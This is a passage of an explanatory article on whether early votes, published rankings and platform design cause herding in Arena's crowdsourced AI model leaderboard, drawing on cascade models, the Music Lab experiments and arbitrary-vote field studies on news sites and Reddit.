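# Herding and early-vote effects in crowdsourced AI model rankings

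## How are AI models ranked by public vote?

Arena is a website that ranks AI models by public vote. A visitor reads two answers from unnamed models and picks the better one, and the site combines millions of these choices into a ranking. Earlier votes, the published ranking and other people's opinions may influence later votes, in which case the ranking depends partly on its own history. Developers and outsiders may also be able to change the ranking on purpose.

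Researchers at UC Berkeley started the site in 2023 as Chatbot Arena. It later became LMArena and, in January 2026, Arena. When it opened, most tests of language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) consisted of fixed questions with known answers. In *Chatbot Arena*, the paper that sets out the site's design, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) object that fixed questions can leak into models' training data and that many questions people ask chatbots have no single correct answer. Asking people which answer they prefer avoids both problems, but the quality of the results then depends on the quality of the voting.

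### One battle

Arena calls a single comparison a battle. It begins when a visitor types a prompt on any subject. The site draws two models, without the visitor's input, and shows their answers side by side as Model A and Model B. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026), a study of votes from 2023 and 2024, lists four voting buttons: A is better, B is better, tie, or both are bad. A visitor who cannot decide can keep chatting with the same two models before voting. After the vote, the site reveals both models' names and draws a new pair for the next prompt, as Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode* explains.

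According to Arena's *FAQ*, the official ranking includes only votes cast before the models' names appear. In Side by Side mode, visitors choose two models by name and compare them. Arena keeps those votes for research but excludes them from the ranking. In Direct mode, visitors talk to one model of their choice and do not vote.

An answer can still reveal which model wrote it by mentioning the model's name or its maker. Chiang and colleagues therefore discard conversations that contain words such as "GPT", "Claude" or "OpenAI".

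Under this procedure, voters don't know which models they are comparing, so, as Chen and colleagues point out, they can't judge them by reputation. Voters also see no running tally. Each visitor writes the prompt and the models answer it on the spot, so usually no one else has voted on that pair of answers.

Arena invites visitors to vote as often as they like, so several votes can come from the same person. Chiang and colleagues describe data from January 2024 in which about 90,000 users account for some 243,000 conversations, an average of 2.7 each. If one person consistently prefers long answers, that preference affects all of their votes.

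### From votes to scores

The simplest ranking would list each model's share of wins. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a critical audit of Arena, explain why that would mislead: a win over a weak opponent would count as much as a win over a strong one, and a fair comparison would require every model to play every other. Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952 that gives each contestant one number for its strength. If model A has strength *a* and model B has strength *b*, the chance that a voter prefers A is

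P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

If two models have equal strengths, each has a predicted one-half chance of winning. Only the difference between the two strengths matters, so adding the same amount to every model's strength changes no prediction, and the zero point of the scale is a convention. Arena looks for the strengths that make the full record of votes most probable. Chiang and colleagues write a vote as 0 or 1, depending on which model won, and note that the method extends to values in between, which can represent ties.

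The published figure, the Arena score, is the same strength on a more familiar scale. Arena multiplies the strengths by 400 and adds 1,000 so that they fall in the range of chess ratings, and calls the step purely cosmetic. On the chess convention, which measures strength in base-10 logarithms, the formula becomes

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((score of B − score of A) / 400))

A lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1, or a 91% chance of winning. A lead of 100 points means a 64% chance, and a lead of 10 points only 51.4%. When two models at the top of the table are a few points apart, voters comparing them directly will split almost evenly.

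A small invented example shows how a model can get a score relative to an opponent it has never met. Three models have played as follows:

| Pair | Battles | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 100 | A won 60, B won 40 |
| B against C | 100 | B won 75, C won 25 |
| A against C | 0 | none |

A's odds against B are 60 to 40, or 1.5, and 400 times the base-10 logarithm of 1.5 is 70, so A is rated 70 points above B. B's odds against C are 3, which puts B 191 points above C. If B is rated 1,000, A is rated 1,070 and C 809, a gap of 261 points between A and C. Multiplying the odds, 1.5 by 3, gives A odds of 4.5 against C, so the model predicts that A would beat C 82% of the time, although no voter has compared the two.

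Suppose A and C then meet in 100 battles, and A wins only 60 instead of the predicted 82. No three scores can reproduce all three results exactly, so the calculation gives the scores that fit best, which are 1,012 for A, 1,000 for B and 879 for C. A's lead over B shrinks from 70 points to 12, although no votes between A and B have changed. Every score in the table depends in this way on votes about other models.

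Ranking model A above model C because A beat B and B beat C is justified only if certain assumptions hold, and Singh and colleagues name three. Preferences have to be transitive, meaning that a model that beats B should also beat any model B beats. The battles have to be a fair sample of how each model performs. A chain of battles also has to connect every model to every other, because two groups of models with no battles between them can't be placed on a common scale.

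Arena lists a model only after it has at least 1,000 votes, and sorts the list by score. It now shows a raw rank and a rank spread for each model. The raw rank is the model's position by score, with no ties. The rank spread gives the best and worst positions the model could hold, given the statistical uncertainty in all the scores.

The site originally calculated scores differently, using Elo, the chess system in which the winner takes points from the loser after every game. The first table appeared in *Chatbot Arena* (2023), a launch post from LMSYS, the Berkeley group's research organisation. It covered one week of votes and ranked Vicuna-13B first with 1,169 points. *Chatbot Arena and the Elo rating system* (2024), a tutorial, reproduces code from Arena's notebook in which one battle can move a rating by at most 4 points. Because each update starts from the current ratings, the same battles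 in a different order produce different final ratings.

LMSYS switched to the Bradley-Terry model in December 2023, when it had about 130,000 votes, and its *Chatbot Arena* update (2023) reported much more stable ratings as a result. A Bradley-Terry fit uses all the votes at once, so their order no longer affects the scores. Earlier results could still affect the ranking, but only by changing how people vote, which models are matched against each other, or what kind of models developers build.

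### Size and business

Arena's table has become commercially important. The site had about 240,000 votes at the start of 2024. By June 2026 it had more than 82 million votes, over 700 million conversations and more than 10 million visitors a month, according to *$100M in eight months*, a statement by the company's chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos. The same statement puts annualised revenue at $100 million. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that this money comes from AI Evaluations, a service that sells detailed performance data to AI developers and other companies, and that customers pay by use, so the income is not guaranteed to recur. Investors valued the company at $1.7 billion in January 2026 (SiliconANGLE, 2026) and at $3.1 billion that October, when it raised another $200 million (HedgeCo.Net, *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million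 Series B*, 2026). Some of Arena's customers are therefore developers whose models it ranks, which gives both Arena and those developers a financial interest in the table, though this is not evidence of favouritism.

### How earlier votes could affect later ones

Social influence is any effect that other people's known choices have on a person's own choice. Herding is a narrower term for choosing what earlier people chose because they chose it, rather than because of one's own judgement of quality. Someone who votes against a favourite because its popularity irritates them is under social influence but is not herding.

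Agreement among voters does not by itself prove herding or an early-vote effect. If ninety people out of a hundred prefer the same answer, it may simply be better. Votes can also shift together without voters copying one another. Chen and colleagues followed pairs of models that did not change between May 2023 and August 2024, and found that the share of blind votes rating both models in the same pair as bad rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. They attribute the rise to voters expecting more as AI in general improved. In 2024, when the data were densest, the stronger model's share of the decisive votes stayed flat, so voters became harder to please without changing their minds about which model was better.

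Cumulative advantage is a process in which being ahead makes further gains more likely. A standard illustration is the Pólya urn, which starts with one red and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it with another of the same colour, and repeats. After many draws, the share of red balls settles at a value that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100%. Neither colour is better, but one usually finishes well ahead because of a few lucky draws at the start.

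The urn is also an example of path dependence, which means that different early events could have put the same contestants in a different final order. Path dependence can occur even when the leader has no advantage. For example, a developer might abandon a promising model after a poor first week of votes, which would change the final ranking.

Applied to Arena, these ideas suggest three separate routes from earlier votes to later ones.

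The anonymity rule makes it hard for voters to copy the crowd. The table is public, so a voter may well know which model is in first place, but voters aren't told which of the two answers came from that model. Copying could still occur if people recognise a model by its style, or think they do. A wrong guess would matter too, because the voter would credit one model with another's reputation.

**The platform shows leading models more often.** In a post about its rules, LMArena said that it gives new models a larger share of battles to collect data on them quickly, and does the same for the best-performing models because visitors want to try them. The current policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, describes public models as typically having an equal chance of being selected, with adjustments that include more battles for new or leading models.

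Extra battles do not in themselves raise a model's score. Under the Bradley-Terry model, winning 60% of 2,000 battles against a given opponent implies the same strength as winning 60% of 1,000, but the estimate is more precise. The mix of opponents, however, can change a score. In the example above, A's results against B and C implied different strengths, and its score would have been higher with more battles against B and fewer against C. Arena corrects for this by giving less weight to each vote from a pair that it draws often. According to its policy, scores therefore remain unbiased however the site sets the draw. The correction does not remove the other benefits of appearing often. As Singh and colleagues observe, every battle sends a real user's prompt to the developers of the two models, so a developer whose models appear more often collects more prompts.

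**Developers adapt to the ranking.** LMArena tells visitors that their votes have already changed how companies train models and which ones they release. This is partly by design, since LMArena shares some of its votes and conversations with developers and lets them test unreleased models on the site under code names. A developer who learns that voters like friendly answers with plenty of headings can train the next model to write that way. That model will win more battles, even if every voter is attentive, independent and unaware of the ranking.

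Whether adaptation makes the ranking worse is debatable. If the table is meant to show which answers people prefer, a model that has learned to please voters deserves its place. Singh and colleagues treat the table as a guide to general quality, so they regard training towards Arena's voters as overfitting, which means improving on the test without improving at what it was supposed to measure. On either view, the outcome is path dependent, because what voters rewarded last year influences which models exist this year.

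### Blind votes and open counts

Most online measures of popularity work quite differently from Arena's. The number of likes on a post, downloads of a freely available model or stars on a code repository appears next to the item, so people see it before they decide whether to add to it.

Exposure directly raises a model's download count. Suppose two models are equally good, and one in ten people who see either model downloads it. If a website lists one of them first and twice as many people see it, it will get twice as many downloads. A site that sorts by downloads will then keep that model at the top, which is cumulative advantage even if every visitor ignores the number. If some visitors take a high number as a sign of quality, herding adds to the effect. On Arena, showing a model twice as often doubles its losses as well as its wins.

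An open count also records only the votes for a model, not how many people looked at it and passed it over or which alternatives they had in mind. In a battle, voters always see both answers, and a vote for one counts against the other.

A bad experience can lower a product's average star rating, much as it can lower a model's score on Arena, but product reviewers can read what others wrote first. Chen and colleagues, summarizing earlier research on online reviews, note that later reviewers react to earlier reviews and that existing ratings affect who decides to post. Arena's voters have no earlier verdicts on their two answers to react to. They still decide whether to vote, however, and LMArena tells them that there is no pressure to do so if they are unsure which answer is better. The ranking therefore reflects the people who had a preference and chose to record it.

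## What happens when people can see what others chose?

A visible count gives people a reason to copy, because those who chose earlier may have known something. Abhijit Banerjee's *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (1992) and *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (1992), by Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch, model what happens when everyone reasons this way. In both models, sensible people can settle on an inferior option and stay with it. The second paper introduced the term "informational cascade" for a run of choices in which each person rationally ignores private evidence and copies earlier choices.

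### How a cascade starts

Suppose A is better than B, but at first the two look equally good to everyone. People choose one after another. Each gets a private hint that points to the better option two times in three. They can see all the earlier choices but none of the earlier hints, and they toss a coin when the evidence is evenly balanced.

The first person follows their hint, so everyone afterwards can tell what it was. The second person makes the same choice if their own hint agrees with it. If it disagrees, the two hints cancel out and the second person flips a coin.

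Suppose the first two people both chose B. The first choice makes the odds 2 to 1 in favour of B. The second choice is weaker evidence, since the second person may have had a hint for A and chosen B on the toss. After a first choice of B, the second person chooses B with probability 5/6 if B is better and 2/3 if A is better, so the second choice multiplies the odds by 5/4, to 5 to 2. A hint for A would halve the third person's odds to 5 to 4, which still favours B, so the third person chooses B regardless of the hint. The fourth person knows that the third choice therefore adds no information, so they and everyone after them face the same odds of 5 to 2 and also choose B.

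If the first two people chose differently, their hints must have differed. The third person then starts from even odds, as the first did.

| First two choices | Chance when A is better | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| A, A | 2/3 × 5/6 = 5/9 | Everyone chooses A |
| B, B | 1/3 × 2/3 = 2/9 | Everyone chooses B |
| One of each | 2/9 | The third person starts afresh |

Since a split only restarts the process, the chance that the group ends in a wrong cascade is 2/9 divided by 7/9, or 2/7. The group is therefore right about 71% of the time, only slightly better than the 67% for one person with one hint. If 101 people followed their own hints without seeing each other's choices, the majority would be right more than 99.9% of the time. The group has the same hints in both cases, but once a cascade begins, people's choices no longer reveal their hints. Cascades usually begin early. After six people,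 the chance that none has started is about 1%.

A long cascade rests on no more evidence than a short one. After a thousand people choose B, the odds in favor of B are still 5 to 2, and two public hints for A would reverse them.

Real people copy less than the model predicts. *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* (van de Rijt, 2019) re-examines a laboratory experiment by Goeree and colleagues, in which groups of 20 or 40 people guessed which of two urns a ball came from. Each participant saw one ball privately and could see all the earlier guesses. Participants took the earlier guesses into account but gave them too little weight for a wrong guess to persist.

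### Popularity without reasoning

In the Pólya urn model, popularity reinforces itself even though nobody reasons about other people's evidence. If red and blue balls represent downloads of two equally good songs, each song's chance of the next download equals its current share of the balls, and each download adds a ball of that song's colour. Starting from one ball of each colour, the chance of drawing red twice in a row is 1/2 × 2/3, or 1/3. Two blues are equally likely, and so is one of each. After 100 draws, every split from 0–100 to 100–0 is also equally likely, with a probability of 1/101.

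If the first draw is red, red has a three-in-four chance of ending up with the majority, whereas the hundredth draw changes red's share by less than one percentage point. Starting with more balls reduces the effect of luck. With 50 of each colour at the start, red's final share falls between about 40% and 60% in 95 cases out of 100. In a market, the starting balls correspond to whatever attracts people before there are any counts to see, such as an appealing title.

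In the cascade model, everyone eventually makes the same choice, while in the urn model an option's share of the choices can level off at any value. Neither model can be used to determine how strongly real people respond to a count of others' choices, or whether a better product eventually overcomes bad luck.

### The Music Lab

A real market runs only once, so nobody can check whether a hit song would be a hit again. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) dealt with this by running the same market several times in parallel. Their website, the Music Lab, offered 48 songs by practically unknown bands. Visitors picked a song from a menu, listened to it, rated it from one to five stars and could then download it for free. They could not download a song without playing it first.

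The site randomly assigned each visitor to one of nine "worlds". In one, the independent world, visitors saw only the names of the bands and songs. In the other eight, they also saw how many times earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. The counts started at zero, and visitors did not know that other worlds existed. About 700 people visited each of these eight worlds, and about 1,400 visited the independent world.

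The researchers ran two experiments with 14,341 participants in total, most of them recruited through a website for teenagers. In the first, in late 2004, the songs appeared in a three-column grid, in a random order for each visitor. The second, which ran until March 2005, used a single column. The most downloaded song was at the top of the column in the worlds with counts, while the order remained random in the independent world.

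To compare the worlds, Salganik and colleagues calculated each song's market share, which is its downloads divided by all downloads in that world. They measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which compares the shares of every pair of songs. For *S* songs with market shares *m*, it is

G = (1 / 2S) × the sum of |mᵢ − mⱼ| over all i and j

G is zero if all songs have equal shares and approaches 1 if one song takes nearly everything.

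Their other measure, unpredictability, compares the same song in different worlds. For each song, they took the difference in market share between two worlds and averaged it over all 28 possible pairs of the eight worlds:

uᵢ = the average of |mᵢ,ⱼ − mᵢ,ₖ| over all pairs of worlds j and k

The overall figure, *U*, is the average of *u* over the 48 songs. For example, if a song has shares of 2%, 3% and 5% in three worlds, the differences are 1, 2 and 3 percentage points, so its unpredictability is their average, 2 points, or 0.02.

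Even without social influence, two groups of 700 people would not download exactly the same songs. To measure this chance difference, the researchers made the independent world twice as large as the others and split it at random into two groups of 700. They repeated the split 1,000 times and averaged the results.

The inequality figures come from *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets* (Salganik and Watts, 2009). The unpredictability figures come from a later analysis of the same data, *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market* (Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues, 2012).

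| Measure | Experiment 1 (grid) | Experiment 2 (single column) |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality, no counts, random order | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| Inequality, eight worlds with counts | 0.28 to 0.42 | 0.45 to 0.56 |
| Unpredictability, no counts, random order | 0.005 | 0.004 |
| Unpredictability, worlds with counts | 0.008 | 0.0127 |

In the second experiment, a song's share of downloads typically differed by 1.3 percentage points between two worlds with visible counts, compared with 0.4 points between two groups who saw no counts. The average song's share was 2.1% (1/48). In both experiments, visible counts made success more unequal and less predictable, and these effects are unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.01).

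Quality still affected a song's success. Salganik and colleagues measured quality by a song's market share in the independent world, so "quality" here means what this audience liked when choosing alone. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. The market shares of the best songs varied most between worlds, while the ranks of songs in the middle were the least predictable.

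Salganik and Watts tested how well a song's popularity among people who couldn't see others' choices predicted its success among people who could. In the second experiment, using this independent popularity reduced the prediction error by only 16% compared with assuming that all songs would have equal shares. They also point out that an accurate count helps visitors choose among unfamiliar songs, but once visitors use it, the final counts become a poorer guide to what people like for anyone studying the market.

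### The count and the place on the list

The ordered list in the second experiment made the counts more noticeable and put popular songs where people would look first.

The first experiment isolates the effect of the count because each visitor saw the grid in a different random order, so no song had a better place overall. Visitors had about a 20% chance of playing the most popular song and a 7% chance of playing one of average popularity. With the ordered list, those chances were almost 50% and about 5%.

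Position also affects choices when no counts are shown. Krumme and colleagues found that in the independent world of the second experiment, visitors were more likely to play songs near the top of the randomly ordered column than songs in the middle. The last song was also played relatively often. When a list is ordered by downloads, the tendency to play songs near the top favours the most downloaded song.

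The two Music Lab experiments don't show exactly how much of the difference between them comes from position, because nobody saw a list ordered by downloads with the counts hidden. The researchers also ran the experiments one after the other, with visitors from different parts of the recruiting website, and the proportion of women rose from 36% to 74%. They doubted that this affected the findings much, but they did not randomly assign visitors to the two layouts. Unpredictability rose by about 50% from the first experiment to the second, but the increase was just short of statistical significance at the usual 0.05 level (p ≈ 0.06).

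Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) give another reason to take position seriously in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*. They repeated the Music Lab with AI models as the audience and reanalysed the original human data. For each world with counts, they compared market shares among the first 30 participants with those among everyone who came later. In the grid experiment, the correlation between early and later shares was only 0.316, while the correlation between shares in the worlds with counts and in the independent world was 0.740. With the ordered list, the correlation between early and later shares was the higher of the two, at 0.723 compared with 0.557.

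Thirty people made only about 35 to 45 downloads in total, spread over 48 songs. That is a noisy sample of taste, so a low correlation is unsurprising. The high correlation in the second experiment needs an explanation. About 4% of the participants largely set the pattern for the rest, but only when their choices also determined the order of the list. Hashemi and colleagues suggest testing this directly by putting the least popular songs at the top. The unpopular songs should gain if people mainly choose what is near the top, whereas people who mainly follow the counts should look further down for the popular ones.

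Krumme and colleagues went further and argued that the counts affected only which songs people tried, not whether they downloaded a song after hearing it. They built a model with two steps. A visitor first picks a song to play, with a probability given by

chance of playing song i ∝ Vᵢ × (α × Aᵢ + Dᵢ)

Here *V* is the visibility of the song's current place on the screen, *A* is the appeal of its title and *D* is its downloads so far. The visitor then downloads the song with a probability that depends only on its quality. The model is a Pólya urn with a starting stock. The constant α sets the weight of the title's appeal relative to downloads. Its best-fit value was 900 for the grid and 200 for the ordered list, so downloads began to outweigh title appeal sooner with the list.

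The model gives an unpredictability of 0.0072 for the first experiment and 0.012 for the second, close to the measured 0.008 and 0.0127. Krumme and colleagues chose α to fit the results, so the match is not an independent test, but it does show that influence on what people try can account for most of the unpredictability.

The evidence that counts left people's opinions of the songs unchanged is weaker. In the independent world, listeners were not especially likely to download the songs with the most appealing titles. This separates a title's appeal from a song's quality, but doesn't show how people react to a count. In the second experiment, visitors who saw counts downloaded 40.1% of the songs they played, compared with 37.7% for visitors who saw no counts. The counts may have led visitors to better songs or made them like what they heard a little more.

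If counts work mainly by directing attention, people who try more songs should depend on them less. A third experiment by Salganik and Watts, which used the ordered list again, is consistent with this. Its 2,930 participants were older and more international, and those who saw counts played 7.2 songs on average instead of 3.5. Inequality was about the same, but unpredictability was lower, and independent popularity now reduced the prediction error by 38%. Salganik and Watts suspect that heavier listening kept good songs from going unnoticed, but they can't be sure because the participants also had different tastes and there were only two worlds with counts.

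### False leaders and lucky starts

In the Music Lab's first three experiments, popular songs gained their lead through real downloads, so most leaders had at least some merit. In a 2008 paper, *Leading the Herd Astray*, Salganik and Watts tested the effect of false popularity. They let popularity develop, then inverted the ranking by swapping the download counts of 24 pairs of songs: the most popular with the least popular, the second with the second from last, and so on. New visitors saw the false counts, and the site added their real downloads to them.

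Most songs that were given a falsely high count did better than they otherwise would have, and most that lost a high count did worse. But the very best songs recovered much of their popularity over time, even after restarting near the bottom. Visitors also downloaded fewer songs overall than in a world with true counts, presumably because the false ranking led them to songs they liked less.

Outside the laboratory, van de Rijt, Kang and colleagues tested the effect of an arbitrary head start in *Field Experiments of Success-Breeds-Success Dynamics* (2014). They picked recipients at random on several live websites and gave them an early success, such as a donation to a crowdfunding project or signatures on a petition. The recipients then attracted more support from other people than similar projects and petitions that didn't get this help. Because the recipients were chosen at random, quality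 can't explain the difference.

Larger gifts brought little more support than small ones. This is hard to reconcile with the simple urn model, in which doubling a song's starting stock greatly improves its prospects. These experiments establish that early luck helps, but they leave open whether a lucky, inferior option can stay ahead of a better one, because a lead can attract support and still shrink.

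### Do the better options catch up?

Van de Rijt reduces this to a comparison of two numbers. Suppose A is worse than B but happens to be ahead. A can keep its lead indefinitely only if it reaches a point where

the chance that the next person chooses A ≥ A's share of the choices so far

If the next person's chance of choosing A is lower than A's share of the choices so far, that share tends to fall. As A's lead shrinks, fewer people are swayed by it, and B catches up. This shift in popularity back towards the order that independent judgements would give is called self-correction.

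In his example, only 15% of people would choose A without knowing what others chose. By chance, 95% of the first group choose it. The next group gives equal weight to its own preferences and to A's popularity, so 55% choose A, halfway between 15% and 95%. Most of this group still choose the inferior option, many of them because of social influence. But if the groups are equally large, A's overall share has already fallen to 75%, so by the same rule only 45% of the third group will choose it.

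The same rule can be written with any weight *w* for popularity:

chance of choosing A = w × (A's share so far) + (1 − w) × (share who would choose A independently)

In the two-colour urn, *w* equals 1, so only popularity counts and nothing pulls the share back. With any smaller weight, A's share eventually falls to the 15% that would choose it independently, but this can take a very long time. Halving the gap between A's popularity and its independent support requires the total number of choices to grow about fourfold when *w* is 0.5, and about a thousandfold when *w* is 0.9. With *w* at 0.9, a gap present after 100 choices would still be half as large after 100,000, so a market could look permanently stuck while it was correcting itself.

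Van de Rijt applied his comparison to six earlier studies in which researchers had made an inferior option look popular. The oldest was Solomon Asch's experiment of the 1950s, in which participants judged which of three lines matched another line after hearing several actors give the same wrong answer. The share of wrong answers fell from 100% among the actors to 37% among the participants, although this result is often cited as proof of people's willingness to conform. When a single person in the group gave the right answer, participants repeated the wrong one only 9% of the time.

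In all six studies, which also covered petitions, crowdfunding projects, wines and songs, the better option was gaining ground. None of the studies was long enough for the process to finish, so van de Rijt ran one that was. People chose between two options, the worse of which started with a false lead. In each of the seven trials, the better option eventually took the lead and kept it.

He concluded that popularity in the Music Lab had largely corrected itself during the experiments and was still doing so when they ended. The original researchers had thought that more participants would have made little difference, because inequality and unpredictability had levelled off. Both observations can be true, because inequality stays the same if two songs exchange places, and both measures use all downloads since the start, so they respond slowly to changes in what recent visitors choose.

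Hashemi and colleagues repeated van de Rijt's test on the human data. They split each world's downloads chronologically into two equal halves and ranked the songs separately by the downloads in each half. They then compared each ranking with the one from the independent world, using a rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. In 15 of the 16 worlds, the second half agreed better with the independent ranking than the first half did. If early luck had compounded, the second half should have agreed less well.

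| Layout | First half | Second half | Worlds that improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid in random order | 0.633 | 0.773 | 8 of 8 |
| List ordered by downloads | 0.575 | 0.660 | 7 of 8 |

The improvement was smaller with the ordered list, and the second half of that experiment agreed less well with independent taste than the second half of the grid experiment. The correlations could not have reached 1, because the independent ranking also contains some chance variation.

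Simulations by Krumme and colleagues suggest that the remaining correction could be slow. They extended their model of the ordered list from 2,500 plays per world to 100,000. Visitors increasingly found the better songs, and downloads per 100 plays rose from 39 to 51. Unpredictability fell from about 0.012 to 0.0083 in simulated worlds with counts, but almost vanished in those without. After 40 times as many plays as in the real experiment, each song's popularity still differed considerably between the simulated worlds with counts.

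### When quality wins

Groups do not always correct an early mistake. *The marginal majority effect* (2024) concerns choices between two options and predicts when the worse one can stay ahead permanently. This depends on how much a bare majority sways people. Suppose 45% would choose A independently and 55% would choose B. If learning that slightly more than half have chosen A raises its support by 10 percentage points, 55% will now choose A, so its lead will grow and the group will stay with A. If its support rises by only 3 points, 48% will choose A, and it will lose its majority.

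In experiments on preferences, facts and matters of taste, a bare majority often influenced people considerably, even when the design didn't draw attention to it. Lock-in occurred where this influence was stronger than the difference in quality between the two options; otherwise, the better option recovered. The weighted average used above cannot produce lock-in because it assumes that influence increases steadily with popularity, but a jump in influence at 50% popularity makes lock-in possible.

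An option that is only slightly better can therefore lose out through lock-in, while a clearly better one is fairly safe. Lock-in does the least harm to the people choosing when the options are almost equal, although it can make a great difference to whoever produced them.

Correction also requires people to keep trying less popular options. Van de Rijt limits his argument to settings where these options remain easy to find, where popularity doesn't make an option more useful and where nobody punishes dissenters. Many markets don't meet all of these conditions. A shop with little shelf space may stop selling an unpopular product before buyers discover it is good, and a messaging app is worth more when more people use it, whatever its quality.

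The order in which a website lists items can influence the outcome. *The Benefits of Social Influence in Optimized Cultural Markets* uses the Music Lab model to study a list of songs ordered by expected downloads, which depend on each song's quality, appeal and current popularity. With this ordering, showing visitors the download counts always increases expected downloads, because the counts direct more visitors to songs they will like. The proof assumes that the site can estimate a song's quality from what people do after trying it.

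In *Taming the Unpredictability of Cultural Markets with Social Influence*, Abeliuk, Berbeglia and colleagues (2017) found in an experiment with science stories that social influence does not inherently make outcomes unpredictable. Ranking the stories by estimated quality instead of popularity weakened the tendency of early leaders to pull further ahead. To estimate quality separately from popularity, a site has to record how many people tried an item and did not choose it.

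## Does one early rating change the ratings that follow?

Visitors to the Music Lab saw how many people had chosen a song. Rating sites also show whether earlier users liked an item, and when the item is new, its rating may come from a single person. To find out how much one rating matters, some researchers have cast arbitrary votes on live websites. Others have looked for products that happened to get a good first review on one site and a bad first review on another.

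### One arbitrary vote

A comment that gets an early up-vote may go on to get more simply because it is good. To account for this, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social influence bias*, randomly chose which comments got the first vote. They worked with an unnamed news site, similar to Reddit, where users post links and comments and vote them up or down.

The experiment ran from December 2010 to May 2011 and covered 101,281 new comments. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Science Shows How Reddit Users Are Like Sheep*, 4,049 of them got an up-vote as soon as they appeared, 1,942 got a down-vote and the other 95,290 got neither. The researchers cast about two up-votes for every down-vote because the site's users voted in roughly that ratio. The users, who did not know about the experiment, then cast 308,515 votes on these comments.

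An arbitrary up-vote made the comment's next viewer 32% more likely to up-vote it. For example, if 50 in 1,000 viewers would have up-voted the comment anyway, 66 would do so after the extra vote. The chance of a down-vote did not change significantly, so users did not correct the inflated scores. At the end of the five months, the comments given an extra up-vote had an average score (up-votes minus down-votes) 25% higher than the control group's.

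Sinan Aral, one of the three researchers, reports in MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Problem With Online Ratings* that the average score on the site was 1.9, and that comments given an arbitrary up-vote were 30% more likely than the others to reach a score of 10. If the control group's average was also close to 1.9, a 25% gain from one arbitrary up-vote is about half a point on average, although a few comments gained far more.

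Arbitrary down-votes on a comment had no lasting effect on its average score. They made later viewers more likely to down-vote it, which is herding, but they also led other viewers to up-vote it. Sean Taylor, one of the researchers, explains in the 2013 *Science* paper on social influence bias that the two reactions cancelled out.

Friends of the person who wrote a comment were quicker to add to an up-vote or offset a down-vote. Duncan Watts, one of the Music Lab researchers, told MIT News, in *How online ratings affect your judgment*, that the different reactions to up-votes and down-votes would be easier to explain if people on this site were generally positive about comments. He asked whether the same would hold elsewhere.

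The effect of an up-vote also depended on the topic. Muchnik and colleagues found herding in politics, culture and society, and business, but could not detect it in economics, IT, fun or general news. They may have missed small effects, since the 4,049 comments averaged fewer than 600 per topic. Matthew Jackson, an economist at Stanford, wondered whether people herd more on subjective or emotional questions, but the experiment was not designed to test this.

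### The same test on Reddit

Glenski, Johnston and Weninger (2015), in *Random Voting Effects in Social-Digital Spaces*, ran a similar experiment on Reddit. From September 2013 to January 2014, their program picked the newest post every two minutes and assigned it an up-vote, a down-vote or no vote, with equal probability. It waited up to 60 minutes before voting, then recorded the post's score four days later. The researchers collected 93,019 posts and subtracted their own vote from each score.

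A second program did the same for 96,486 comments on posts that were becoming popular. Glenski and Weninger (2016) report both sets of results in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*.

| | Comments on the unnamed news site | Reddit posts | Reddit comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average final score after an up-vote | 25% higher | 11% higher | No significant gain |
| Average final score after a down-vote | About the same | 5% lower | 37% lower |
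| Chance of a very high score after an up-vote | 30% higher (score of 10) | 25% higher (score of 2,000) | Little change |

These averages come from a very uneven distribution. At least half of the Reddit posts finished with a score of 2 or less, while a few reached the thousands. An up-vote did not change the median score of 2. A down-vote lowered the median to 1 but did not make a very high score less likely.

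The experiments all show that an arbitrary up-vote can raise the final score, but their results differ on whether users make up for an arbitrary down-vote. One likely reason is that the sites displayed items differently. *Meta*, a LessWrong forum discussion of the experiment on the unnamed news site, points out that the site did not sort comments by popularity. An up-vote there changed the number next to a comment but not the comment's position. On Reddit, an up-vote also moves a post up the page, where more people see it.

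Glenski and Weninger think this extra visibility explains most of the gain for posts. Most votes on Reddit are up-votes, so a post that more people see will usually gain points even if they all ignore its score. The result for posts is therefore good evidence of cumulative advantage, but weaker evidence of herding.

Visibility may also explain the large drop for comments. Reddit shows only the top 200 comments on a post by default, and in a long discussion one down-vote can be enough to hide a new comment from readers who might have voted it back up. An up-vote could add less visibility, because the program chose comments on posts that were already attracting attention.

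Some readers may not have seen the comment scores. Aral mentions that in 2013 Reddit began letting moderators temporarily hide the scores of new comments to reduce bandwagon voting. If many of the communities in the experiment did this, the hidden scores would have weakened any herding on up-votes.

Up-votes did not significantly raise the average score of comments, but tests that compare whole distributions of scores, which suit such uneven data better, found a difference between up-voted comments and the control group. That difference largely disappeared when the program waited an hour before voting. For posts, delaying the vote by up to an hour had little effect.

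As on the unnamed site, the effect varied between communities. Among the 500 Reddit communities with the most posts in the sample, 22% showed a significant effect of up-votes and 21.6% a significant effect of down-votes, but only 5.4% showed both. A community's number of posts did not predict whether it would show an effect. In *Counterfactual Voting Adjustment for Quality Assessment and Fairer Voting in Online Platforms*, Liu, Wang and Lee (2025) estimated herding and the effect of position separately for each of 120 question-and-answer communities and also found large differences.

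### The first product review

Casting arbitrary votes on products is harder to justify, because a false bad review could reduce a company's sales. Godinho de Matos notes in *Culling the Herd* that such experiments are rare in real markets. Ordinary sales data can't replace them, because good products tend to get good ratings both early and late.

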